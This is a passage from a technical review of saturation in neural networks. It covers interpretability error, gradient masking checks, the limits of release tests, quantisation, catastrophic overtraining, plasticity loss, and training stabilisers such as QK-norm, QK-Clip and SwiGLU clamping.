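The correction worked well when the model had to choose the right name, but barely helped with factual recall. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect of one attention head by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th when its real effect ranked seventh.

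Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a changed activation. The curvature of a feed-forward unit's own activation function had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the whole network's response, and using the unit's curvature to correct the estimates made them worse. This doesn't contradict the findings on saturated attention, because the softmax comes after the queries and keys, so when a researcher patches a query or key, the softmax is part of the rest of the network. But the study measured error of every kind, so its percentages don't show how much of the error came from saturation.

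A correction for curvature can also fail in a saturated head, because a flat curve has little curvature. In the two-token example, where the weight changes by −0.9999, a single step moves the estimate only from −0.0009 to −0.01. Five steps bring it to −0.86, because some of them land on the steep part of the curve.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the original estimate. In the two-token example the score is 10, far above their recommended threshold of 0.3, so it would flag the estimate, which remains badly wrong after the one-step correction. In Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of estimates with an error above 50%. It flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

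### Checks for a misleading gradient

The simplest check is to make changes of several sizes and measure the result. In the head with a logit gap of 10, reducing the gap by 0.1 lowers the top weight by only 0.000005. Reducing it by 5 lowers the weight by 0.007, and reducing it by 10 lowers it by 0.5. Testing only the smallest change would therefore be as misleading as using the gradient. But very large changes can put the network into a state that no real text produces. Replacing an activation with its value from another real prompt makes this less likely.

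Researchers can check attribution scores by intervening directly on the network. They usually patch the components with the highest estimates, which reveals overestimated effects but not the components that the method missed. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to calculate, at a chosen confidence level, an upper limit on the size of any missed effect.

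This calculation assumes that the effects of different components roughly add up, but self-repair breaks this assumption. Patching two redundant components separately shows no effect for either, so researchers also have to patch them together. If each component has a 10% chance of being selected, only about 1% of random groups will contain both.

For tests that search for a harmful change to the input, the corresponding check is a search that uses no gradients. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a misleading gradient:

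- Random search finds successful changes where gradient-based search finds none.
- Tests without access to the network's internals do better than tests with full access.
- A single gradient step works better than many small ones.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.
- The success rate stays below 100% even when the test can change the input without limit.

An unsuccessful random search is weak evidence of robustness, because it can easily miss a rare change that works.

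Researchers later began to treat the five signs as a complete test, concluding that a defence was sound if it showed none of them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reject that conclusion because the signs miss some cases of masked gradients, including some in defences that add random noise to the network.

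## New inputs, number formats and further training

Release tests measure a model with a particular set of weights, number format and inputs. After release, users may send it other kinds of input, a provider may store its weights in fewer bits to save memory, and a customer may train it further. Any of these changes can make the test results a poor guide to how the model behaves in use, and saturation is only one possible reason.

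### A gate that opens outside the tested range

Suppose a unit inside a model controls an unwanted behaviour, and its output is the probability that the behaviour appears:

σ(50(x − 0.8)),

where σ is the logistic function and x measures some property of a request on a scale from 0 to 1.

| x | Summed input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −15 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.6 | −10 | 0.000045 |
| 0.7 | −5 | 0.0067 |
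| 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.993 |

If the testers try only requests with x up to 0.6, the output never exceeds 0.00005. At x = 0.9, the output is about 0.993, so the model would misbehave almost every time.

The output rises within the tested range, but sampling is unlikely to reveal it. At x = 0.6, the testers would need about 22,000 attempts to expect a single failure, and at x = 0.5 about 3.3 million. A unit with its threshold at 5 instead of 0.8 would never open on this scale, yet it would give almost the same test results.

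Like the steep refusal gate in the earlier example, this gate gives almost no warning in its output. With a factor of 5 instead of 50, the output would already be 0.27 at x = 0.6.

### What zero failures can establish

A test with no failures does support a claim about how rare failures are. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate for which this chance is still at least 5% is

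p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, then, zero failures in 10,000 tests puts the failure rate below about 0.03%.

The bound applies only to requests drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose 10,000 tests of the steep gate, all with x at or below 0.6, find no failures, but 1% of the requests in use have an x of 0.9 or more. The failure rate in use is then about 1%, more than 30 times the bound.

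A moderate shift in the inputs is manageable. If no kind of request is more than r times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in the tests, so the bound becomes 3r/n. With 10,000 clean tests and an r of 10, that is 0.3%. But if the tests leave out a kind of request that occurs in use, no finite r exists and this method gives no useful bound.

The tests also have to be independent. If a developer makes 10,000 prompts by rewording 50 originals, and all the versions of an original tend to succeed or fail together, the results provide little more evidence than 50 tests would, and the bound is about 6%.

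Measurements of activations have the same limit. Chen and colleagues repeated parts of their survey on random subsets of 1,000 texts. In the four models they checked, the standard deviation of the peak activation was at most about 10% of its mean, so the peaks are stable for that mixture of text. But no text was longer than 4,096 tokens, and several of the models accept between 32,000 and 128,000. The researchers warn that longer contexts or rare inputs could change the maxima.

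### Switches in real models

Individual components of real models change state between kinds of text. One attention head in Llama 2-7B is dormant on Wikipedia text but active on computer code. This is a much weaker case than the gate in the example, because the observation is only about where the head attends. It does not show that the change alters the model's answers or that a near-zero slope made the change abrupt.

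Behaviour can also change abruptly without saturation. Many systems always output the most likely token, so if a small change in the prompt moves the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer flips, even though the softmax is most sensitive, and so least saturated, at that point. Gentle curves in successive layers can also combine into a steep one.

Researchers could test whether a particular unit is responsible by writing a series of prompts that moves gradually from familiar to unfamiliar, and recording both the model's answer and the unit's summed input. Where the answer changes suddenly, they could hold the unit at its earlier value and run the prompt again. If the old answer returns, the unit is part of the cause. Showing that its saturation also made the change hard to foresee would take a second experiment, using networks with a planted gate whose threshold stays at 0.8 while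 its steepness varies. Forecasters would see only the results up to x = 0.6 and predict the rest, and researchers would check whether the forecasters' errors grow with the steepness.

### How one large value sets the scale

Quantisation replaces each number with the nearest of a small set of values. A simple 4-bit scheme stores each weight as a whole number of steps from −7 to 7, where the step is one-seventh the size of the largest weight. If the largest weight is 0.7, the step is 0.1 and a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2. A single weight of 7 would raise the step to 1, and the weight of 0.23 would become 0. Quantisation software divides the weights into small groups, typically of 128, each with its own step, so that one large weight reduces precision only in its own group.

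Activations are harder to handle because they depend on the input. A common approach is to run the model on a set of calibration texts and set the step from the largest activation seen. If the largest was 100 and a new text later produces 300, the system stores 100. A new kind of input can therefore degrade a quantised model's output more than the original's.

Longer training may raise the peaks, but the one available series suggests the effect on precision is small. A 34% rise, as in the Ling-mini checkpoints, makes each quantization step 34% larger, which loses less than half a bit. Fine-tuning can lower the peak. Chen and colleagues measured a peak of 30,848 in Qwen2.5-32B and 22,144 in the instruction-tuned version, but found no change in the 1.5-billion-parameter pair.

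The main studies of training length and quantisation round the weights and leave the activations in a 16-bit format. They therefore test how much a model's performance drops when its weights change slightly, not whether its activations exceed the limit of a number format.

### Does longer training make a model harder to quantise?

In 2024, the evidence seemed to say yes. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, as part of a study with 465 training runs. They then rounded the weights with GPTQ, a method that uses sample text to keep each layer's output close to the original. The resulting rise in loss fitted the formula

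δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits, and C, a, b and c are positive constants. Because a and b came out similar, the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. Each bit removed multiplies it by the same factor.

For a fixed model and number of bits, the loss after quantisation is then a falling term plus a rising one:

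B × D^(−β) + K × D^a + constant.

The first term is the ordinary benefit of more data, and K combines the factors in δ that don't depend on D. The sum is lowest where D^(a+β) = βB/(aK). Past that point, more pretraining makes the quantised model worse, even though the unquantised model keeps improving. Kumar and colleagues suggested that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so disturbing them does more damage. This looked like a serious problem for current practice, because a common estimate of the most efficient ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, and Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000.

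But a longer run usually differs from a shorter one in more than the amount of data. Developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the models in the 2024 study followed a cosine schedule, which lowers it gradually over the whole run. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) separated the effects of data and learning rate by studying runs that hold the learning rate constant for most of training and lower it only in a short final phase, the cooldown.

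They quantised hundreds of checkpoints from six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. They measured the relative increase in loss, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 counts as 5%. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the quantisation error rose quickly at first, stayed roughly level over trillions of tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. In the OLMo 2 models, the error rose gradually during a slow cosine decay and jumped during the steep decay that followed.

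Many things changed together in these runs, which other people had trained, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained their own models. They trained a model with 160 million parameters at a constant learning rate up to 100 billion tokens, and started separate cooldowns at several points from 12 billion tokens onwards. The error after each cooldown was about the same, regardless of the number of tokens. They also repeated the 2024 comparison at 70 and 160 million parameters. With cosine schedules, the error grew with the amount of data, as Kumar and colleagues had found. With a constant rate and a cooldown, it grew more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one, so training length mattered much less than the original formula implies.

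Other settings changed the error too:

- A higher peak learning rate gave a lower quantisation error, in one comparison at almost the same unquantised loss.
- Stronger weight decay also lowered the error, but by less.
- Averaging the weights of several checkpoints gave 3-bit models that matched or beat those from a cooldown.

Post-training can also change how much quantisation harms a model. In SmolLM3, the damage from 3-bit rounding fell when the developers extended the context length, grew sharply during a later phase of training on reasoning data, and fell again during instruction and preference training. A quantisation test on one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of how well the next will tolerate quantisation.

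### Sharpness and saturation

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suspect that sharpness connects these results. Sharpness measures how steeply the loss curves upwards as the weights move away from their trained values. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance d along a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about ½hd². In their runs, a lower learning rate left the quantised weights closer to the originals, but the loss rose more because the curvature was much higher. For example, halving the distance while raising the curvature eightfold doubles the increase in loss.

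Saturation is different from sharpness and often reduces it. A saturated softmax barely reacts to small changes in its query and key weights, so it makes the loss flatter in those directions. If longer training only saturated more attention heads, one might expect rounding to do less harm. The exception is a head with two nearly tied tokens, where a small error can move all the weight from one to the other. The study measured the curvature of the loss, not the slopes of individual components, so it doesn't show how much such heads contribute.

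Outliers don't explain the results well either. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis and Ashkboos (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimisers and then quantised them. Neither the ratio of the largest value to the mean nor kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, predicted which optimiser's models would hold up best. Outliers may still matter among models trained with the same optimiser. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens with methods meant to prevent outliers. It did much better in 4 bits than a comparison model trained with Adam, but its developers changed the optimiser and the architecture together, so the result doesn't show which change helped. The model was trained on over 700 tokens per parameter, so it does show that long training doesn't have to ruin quantisation.

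A controlled test would vary the training length and the cooldown separately, and limit the attention logits in half of the runs. Dividing a channel's activations by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights for that channel by 10 would also change the range of the activations without changing saturation. The unquantised model would still compute the same function, so any difference after quantisation must come from the number format.

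A provider can avoid most of this uncertainty by running the release tests on the quantised model. A developer that publishes the weights and leaves others to quantise them does not have this option.

### Catastrophic overtraining

Fine-tuning moves the weights further than rounding does, and here too more pretraining can make the result worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged over three runs.

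Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to its last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token version did about as well as one pretrained on half as many tokens. When the researchers trained the checkpoints to work with images, the image scores kept rising with more pretraining, but some of the older language skills got worse. They saw no catastrophic overtraining in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens.

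The two OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had been trained on, the more the noise raised its perplexity on web text. With enough noise, perplexity fell and then rose again as pretraining got longer, because the growing sensitivity eventually outweighed the gain from extra training.

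Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Even with the best learning rate for each task, longer pretraining eventually left some models worse at predicting ordinary web text after training on mathematics or Python code. On two classification tasks, it also made them worse at the tasks themselves.

Springer and colleagues then proved that the effect can occur in a network of two matrices with no activation function. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength s reduces the loss by s². It also gives noise in the weights something new to disturb, which adds 2dγ²s, where d is the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. The net change is

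(2dγ² − s) × s,

so the feature helps only if s is larger than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, that limit is 2. Learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the noisy loss by 3, and learning one of strength 1 raises it by 1.

A network like this cannot saturate, because every part of it is linear. Catastrophic overtraining can therefore happen without saturation, though saturation could still contribute to it in real models.

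### The learning rate again

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the problem more to the falling learning rate than to the number of tokens. In simple settings, sharpness tends to grow until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, because training becomes unstable beyond that. Cutting η from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises this limit from 2,000 to 20,000. Large language models don't follow the rule exactly, since they use noisier data and more complicated optimisers.

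To test the idea, they added noise to checkpoints of five open models and measured how much the predictions changed. In the two models trained with a constant learning rate and a cooldown, SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, this sensitivity stayed flat until the cooldown and then rose steeply. SmolLM3 checkpoints from the cooldown onward also lost more of their general abilities when fine-tuned at a high learning rate. The researchers find this convincing but say they cannot claim causality.

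Springer and colleagues' experiment with small models seems to contradict them, since every run ended at a learning rate of zero, but it doesn't fully separate the two explanations. A cosine schedule stretches with the run, so a longer run gets far more training at very low rates. The final tenth of the schedule, where the learning rate is tiny, covers 0.4 billion tokens in a run of 4 billion and 12.8 billion in a run of 128 billion.

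Results from runs without a cooldown support Rofin and colleagues. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yano, Kiyono and colleagues kept the learning rate constant to the end in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Models with a falling rate could look better after pretraining, but the constant-rate models did better after fine-tuning, including in runs that were long for the model's size. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) targeted sharpness directly with an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss. Sharpness along the direction of fine-tuning still grew with the number of tokens, but more slowly, and fine-tuning raised the loss less.

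The result of a release test of how easily a model can be fine-tuned depends on the fine-tuning method as well as the checkpoint. Rofin and colleagues' models forgot less at the same fine-tuning loss when the fine-tuning steps were smaller. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage from overtraining when the training objective shifts gradually from pretraining to instructions, or when some pretraining text stays in the mixture.

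To isolate the causes, researchers could save checkpoints from a constant-rate run at several token counts, keep an uncooled copy of each, and cool the originals down for the same number of steps. They would then fine-tune all the models in the same way. If saturation contributes, the slopes of the softmaxes and activation functions before fine-tuning should help predict the damage even among models with the same token count, cooldown and sharpness.

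### Loss of plasticity

A saturated network should be hard to change, because small slopes produce small gradients. Catastrophic overtraining looks more like the opposite, since fine-tuning changes the weights and the model loses some of what it already knew. Saturation would fit better with loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes slower to learn anything new after long training.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for plasticity loss in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings. In each cycle, the models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each. They went through up to 48 cycles, with fresh text each time. After each cycle, the researchers trained a temporary copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the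 eight languages, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

At first, most of the models became faster at learning Vietnamese, as expected after practice with other languages. Later they all became slower. The two smallest declined from the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model declined only after the seventh. The effects are small. The largest model's score improved by at most a little over 1.5%, and when the researchers tested more frequently, differences between languages often obscured the decline.

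The onset followed the formula

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters and T counts blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by about 77%. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts an onset after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion, after about 9 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that this agrees roughly with the OLMo results, but it extends the formula well beyond the sizes they trained.

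The decline also appeared in three small models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so sudden changes of language were not the only cause. A learning-rate cooldown, the explanation that best fits catastrophic overtraining, doesn't explain this result, because the learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up in each block.

Researchers disagree about whether catastrophic overtraining is a form of plasticity loss. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count it as one, but Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more plastic, because they learn new material quickly and also forget old material quickly. The OLMo-1B results partly support both views, since longer pretraining lowered the scores for instruction following but not those for images. Much of the disagreement arises because one study tracks how fast a model learns new text, while the others mostly track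 what it forgets.

### Dormant units and collapsed heads

In the same experiment, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested whether inactive components explain the slowdown. They called a unit dormant if its average absolute output was at most 1% of the average for its layer. They called an attention head collapsed if its average entropy was below a tenth of the maximum, which is roughly the entropy of attention split equally between two tokens.

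| Model | Dormant units | Attention | Slowdown begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12M | no increase after cycle 5 | first layer increasingly collapsed | after cycle 1 |
| 53M | over 95% of the eighth layer | ninth layer collapsed for several cycles, then recovered | after cycle 7 |
| 106M | nearly 80% of the tenth layer | fewer collapsed heads over time | after cycle 8 |

Whole layers clearly developed faults in these models, but the faults don't track the slowdown in learning. The 12-million-parameter model was affected most, and its learning kept slowing after its share of dormant units had stopped rising. In the 106-million-parameter model, learning slowed while the share of collapsed heads fell. The average size of the parameters tracked the slowdown no better. The researchers conclude that they have found no "smoking gun" for it.

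Their measures are also only indirect evidence of saturation. The models used GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. A GELU unit with a small average output may have very negative input sums, where the slope is close to zero, or sums near zero, where the slope is about 0.5 and the unit can still learn. An attention head that splits its attention evenly between two tokens nearly counts as collapsed, even though its softmax is at its most sensitive.

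*SingularClip* (2026) lists two other mechanisms that slow learning without saturating anything. One is out-of-date information in the optimiser, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues avoided by resetting the optimiser for every block. The other is weight growth. When a normalisation layer follows a set of weights, doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, so each step of plain gradient descent turns the weights by only a quarter of the previous angle. The layer learns more slowly even though every activation and every slope after the normalisation is the same as before.

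Researchers could separate these possibilities by training several copies of one old checkpoint on the same new language. Before training, they would reset the units with near-zero slopes in one copy and an equal number of healthy units in another. In a third, they would shrink only the weights that normalisation makes safe to rescale. If only the first copy recovered its learning speed, saturation would be the likely cause. Reinforcement learning would need a separate comparison, because it can also be slow when a model's output probabilities are so concentrated that it rarely samples a better answer.

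## Ways to limit saturation during a run

Later training doesn't reliably undo saturation, so developers try to prevent it or stop it early. They can restrain the attention logits, the activations or the router, slow training down, or restart it from an earlier checkpoint. Some of these methods create flat regions of their own.

### Query-key normalisation

Query-key normalisation, or QK-norm, rescales every query and key to a fixed length before an attention head takes their dot product. In the version without learned multipliers, each vector of d numbers has length √d after rescaling. The logit is the dot product divided by √d, so it becomes √d times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With d = 64, it always lies between −8 and 8. For the same d, if a query and a key each have length 40 and the cosine is 0.9, the logit is 180 without normalisation and 7.2 with it.

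QK-norm blocks the main way logits grow. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) found the same growth in small models at high learning rates and attributed it to longer queries and keys, not to closer alignment between them. A head with QK-norm can still saturate through alignment alone. For example, if one token among 1,000 has a logit of 8 and the rest have −8, that token gets 99.99% of the attention weight.

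QK-norm's limit on the logits weakens as its learned multipliers, called gains, grow. If the gains on the queries and keys both reach 3, the largest possible logit rises from 8 to 72. In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a report on a model for tabular data, the gains in one layer kept growing while the training loss stayed nearly constant, and the gradient norm rose only later. A developer who relies on QK-norm therefore still needs to monitor the gains.

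The effect of normalisation also depends on which numbers the model normalises together. Some models normalise a layer's queries as one long vector, which limits the vector's total length but not each head's share of it. Suppose a layer has 32 heads of 128 numbers each. If one head accounts for the whole length of both the query and key vectors, its logits can be 32 times larger than if each head were normalised separately. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes persistent logit growth in models with this design trained with Muon. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth in otherwise identical runs.

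QK-norm can slow learning. *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability* (2025) reports that QK-norm stabilised training on long texts but reduced the loss much more slowly than the paper's own design, in which some heads attend only to nearby tokens.

### Soft-capping

Soft-capping leaves the queries and keys alone and compresses the logits themselves. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the formula

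z → c × tanh(z/c),

with a cap c of 50 in the attention layers and 30 for the final scores over the vocabulary. Small logits pass almost unchanged, and no logit can exceed the cap.

The tanh used to cap attention logits can itself saturate. If two tokens have logits of 200 and 100, the gap of 100 saturates an uncapped softmax, leaving its gradient at practically zero. A cap of 50 turns the logits into 49.97 and 48.20, so the top token's weight is 0.85 and the softmax responds well to changes in the capped logits. But the slope of the cap at 200 is only 0.0013, so very little of the gradient reaches the original logit. The cap also does almost nothing about milder saturation. It turns logits of 20 and 0 into 19 and 0, which still saturate the softmax.

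A cap intended to stabilise training can also make the finished model harder to understand, because it can make gradient-based analysis less accurate. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) studied interventions on Gemma 2's internal states and found that the raw final scores typically lay at 1.4 times the cap, where the slope is about 0.22. On tasks with two possible answers, a first-order prediction of the largest effect an intervention could have was off by a median of 28%, compared with 2.1% to 5.6% in models without a cap. Removing the cap eliminated most of the difference. The cap did no known harm to the model's answers.

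### QK-Clip in Kimi K2

Moonshot AI rejected both soft-capping and QK-norm for Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 32 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the dot products can still grow excessively before the soft cap applies, and QK-norm can't be used with latent attention, which saves memory by never storing the full keys when the model generates text. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) later rearranged the calculation so that QK-norm and latent attention can work together.

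Moonshot's alternative, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each training step, it works as follows:

1. The optimiser updates the weights as usual.
2. For each head, the software looks up S, the largest attention logit in the batch, which the model already computed during the step.
3. If S is at or below the threshold of 100, the head's weights stay as they are.
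4. If S is above 100, the software computes γ = 100/S and multiplies the head's query and key weights by √γ each.

If S is 400, γ is 0.25, so both sets of weights halve and every logit in the head falls to a quarter of its value. In latent attention, all the heads share the part of each key that encodes position, so QK-Clip leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the head's query by the full γ.

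Moonshot had reason to expect trouble because the largest logits had quickly passed 1,000 in a trial with 53 billion parameters and plain Muon. In Kimi K2, they rose to the limit of 100, stayed there, and began to decline after about 30% of the training steps. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads exceeded the limit at least once. After that, none did, so QK-Clip made no further changes. The run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

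No one trained an identical Kimi K2 without QK-Clip, so the run doesn't show that the method prevented a failure. The evidence that it does little harm comes from two 3-billion-parameter models, one of them clipped at a much stricter threshold of 30. Its loss was almost the same as the unclipped model's, and Moonshot found no statistically significant drop on other tests. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) compares two small models trained with the same data, optimiser and learning rate, one of which had a related cap on its query and key weights. The capped model's loss stayed between 3.0 and 3.1, while the uncapped model crashed at about step 104,000 and reached a loss of 5.18.

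QK-Clip stops runaway growth, but as noted earlier, a limit of 100 still leaves the softmax room to saturate.

### Clamping SwiGLU

OpenAI's gpt-oss models and DeepSeek's V4 models clamp values inside SwiGLU, which outputs SiLU(g) × u, where g is the gate sum and u is the linear part. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek kept u between −10 and 10 and capped g at 10 throughout training, which used 32 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 33 trillion for the larger one. The gate needs no lower limit because SiLU is already close to zero when g is very negative. These limits keep the output between about −100 and 100.

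Clamping is a form of saturation. With a limit of 10, linear parts of 12 and 40 both become 10, and the slope beyond the limit is exactly zero. When a token's u is over the limit, the weights that produce u receive no gradient from that token, so training on it can't bring u back below the limit. Training on other tokens, weight decay or changes in earlier layers may still do so.

The size of the outputs will look healthy however many values the clamp flattens, so a developer needs to track the share of clamped values in each expert as well. A developer could also run a saved checkpoint with a higher limit and see whether its answers change. This use of clamping statistics is an inference from how the clamp works. DeepSeek's account of the clamp covers outliers, stability and performance, but not the number of values it flattens.

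Developers report different results from clamping. DeepSeek found that it eliminated outliers without harming performance, and clipping also kept expert outputs bounded in *Step 3.5 Flash*. But *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the gpt-oss version of the clamp reduced activations but still left outliers. *PowLU* describes a 124-billion-parameter model whose developers switched to clipped SwiGLU partway through training, which delayed a loss spike but didn't prevent it. The paper proposes a rival activation function, so the comparison isn't neutral. Timing may partly explain the different results, since DeepSeek's models had the clamp from the start and could adapt to it.

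The effect of clipping also depends on where it is applied. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) clipped the residual stream, where massive activations occur in trained models. Training diverged early with a limit of 100 or less. With a limit of 1,000, the loss spiked often and ended 0.006 higher. These results fit the earlier finding that setting massive activations to zero ruins a trained model.

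A penalty on large values avoids the flat region. The AliceAI developers added a term to the loss based on

log(e^(y₁) + … + e^(yₙ)),

where y₁ to yₙ are the outputs of an expert layer. The gradient of this expression is a softmax, so for outputs of 20, 10 and 0, more than 99.99% of it falls on the 20. Unlike a clamp, the penalty keeps pushing an extreme value down however large it gets, though it ignores large negative outputs. It prevented the loss spike, with no observed drop in benchmark scores. Extra normalisation, combined with a change to the residual connections, had also stabilised the activations, but it slowed training by about 5%.

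### Balancing the router

Router balancing spreads tokens over the experts so that none of them goes unused. One method adds a term to the loss that penalizes uneven loads. DeepSeek's method gives each expert a bias that affects only whether the router selects it. After each step, the software raises the bias of underused experts and lowers that of overused ones, by 0.001 in DeepSeek-V4. A very small penalty also discourages extreme imbalance within a single text.

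Fixed-size corrections to the load on each expert can overshoot. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* describes early training runs of Trinity Large, a model with about 400 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. Some experts stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving, because the corrections were the same size for small and large imbalances, which kept the loads oscillating. Arcee AI, the developer, then made the corrections proportional to the imbalance and smoothed them over time. Because time was short, it added five other stabilising measures at the same time. The full run had no loss spikes, but no one can say which of the six changes was responsible.

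These methods mainly prevent dead experts. As shown earlier, a perfectly balanced router can still be saturated on every token.

The router z-loss, a penalty on the router's scores, can also miss saturation. It uses the same logarithm as the AliceAI penalty, usually squared. Scores of 20, 10 and 0 incur a large penalty, while scores of 0, −10 and −20 incur almost none. The router is equally saturated in both cases because the gaps between the scores are the same.

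### Lower learning rates

A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, so the weights are less likely to grow uncontrollably. This particularly slows the growth of attention logits, because they increase with both the query and the key weights.

Lowering the learning rate for the whole model slows learning in every part, including those that were working well. As with the cooldowns discussed earlier, it can also leave the model sharper and more sensitive to quantisation. It doesn't reverse saturation that has already developed. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) instead sets separate learning rates for particular weights to limit how much the logits change.

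### Rollback and Anticipatory Routing

Rollback discards recent training and resumes from an earlier checkpoint. This works when the cause was chance, such as an unlucky batch, but a persistent cause will usually produce the same failure again. DeepSeek found that simple rollbacks stopped the loss spikes in its V4 runs only temporarily. The spikes consistently coincided with outliers in the expert layers, and routing seemed to make the outliers worse.

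DeepSeek therefore combined rollback with a temporary change it calls Anticipatory Routing. If the delay is ten steps, then at step 100 the software fetches the data for step 110, uses the current weights to choose experts for it, and stores the choices. At step 110, the model processes the data with its new weights but sends each token to the experts chosen earlier. This interrupts the loop between routing and outliers because a sudden change in the weights can't immediately alter the routing.

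When a detector finds a loss spike, the software automatically rolls back a short distance and turns on Anticipatory Routing, then returns to normal training after a while. Training takes about 20% longer while the method is active, so using it for 5% of a run would add about 1% to the total time. DeepSeek says the method averted loss spikes without harming performance, but doesn't fully understand why it works. The detector would miss a fault that leaves the loss unchanged, such as StepFun's runaway expert.

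### Several treatments for one fault

Reports on large runs seldom show what would have happened with a different treatment. In *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in small models. They trained GPT-2 with a known arithmetic fault, in which the attention software kept its running totals in a 16-bit format. The fault made the query weights and then the logits grow until training collapsed.

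The researchers' monitor averages each query's largest logit within each layer, using four fixed texts. It raises an alarm if any layer's average exceeds 30. They tried different responses to the alarm while leaving the fault in place.

| Response to the alarm | Final training loss |
|---|---|
| None | 9.86 and 10.61 |
| Roll back, reshuffle the data and reset the optimiser | 8.86 and 9.40 |
| Change how the softmax handles rounding | 6.45 and 8.07 |
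| Cut the learning rate tenfold | 6.65 |
| Clip the lengths of queries and keys | 3.67 and 3.70 |
| Switch on QK-norm permanently | within 0.03 of runs that had it from the start |

The treatments that acted on the queries and keys worked, while the general ones failed. The rollbacks started after the trouble had begun, so an earlier checkpoint might have delayed the failure, but it would not have removed the fault. A soft cap on the logits also worked, but only when the cap itself saturated and its near-zero slope blocked the gradient that kept enlarging the queries and keys.

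QK-norm also prevented collapse when the researchers moved the fault to other parts of the network. But the gradients in the treated runs were still wrong, so a stable loss after treatment is poor evidence that the cause is gone. When developers can find the source, they should repair it directly, as with 32-bit running totals here.

The models had at most about 350 million parameters and the faults were introduced deliberately, so the ranking of treatments may not hold for other causes. For example, QK-norm would not help with a runaway expert.

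### Before the run or during it?

Developers can build these methods into the design or add them after a problem appears. Marin, an open project of the nonprofit Open Athena, has done both. Its earlier 32-billion-parameter model developed loss spikes after a hurried start, so the team made several changes during training, notably adding QK-norm. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the model "somehow limped across the finish line", though it turned out to be good.

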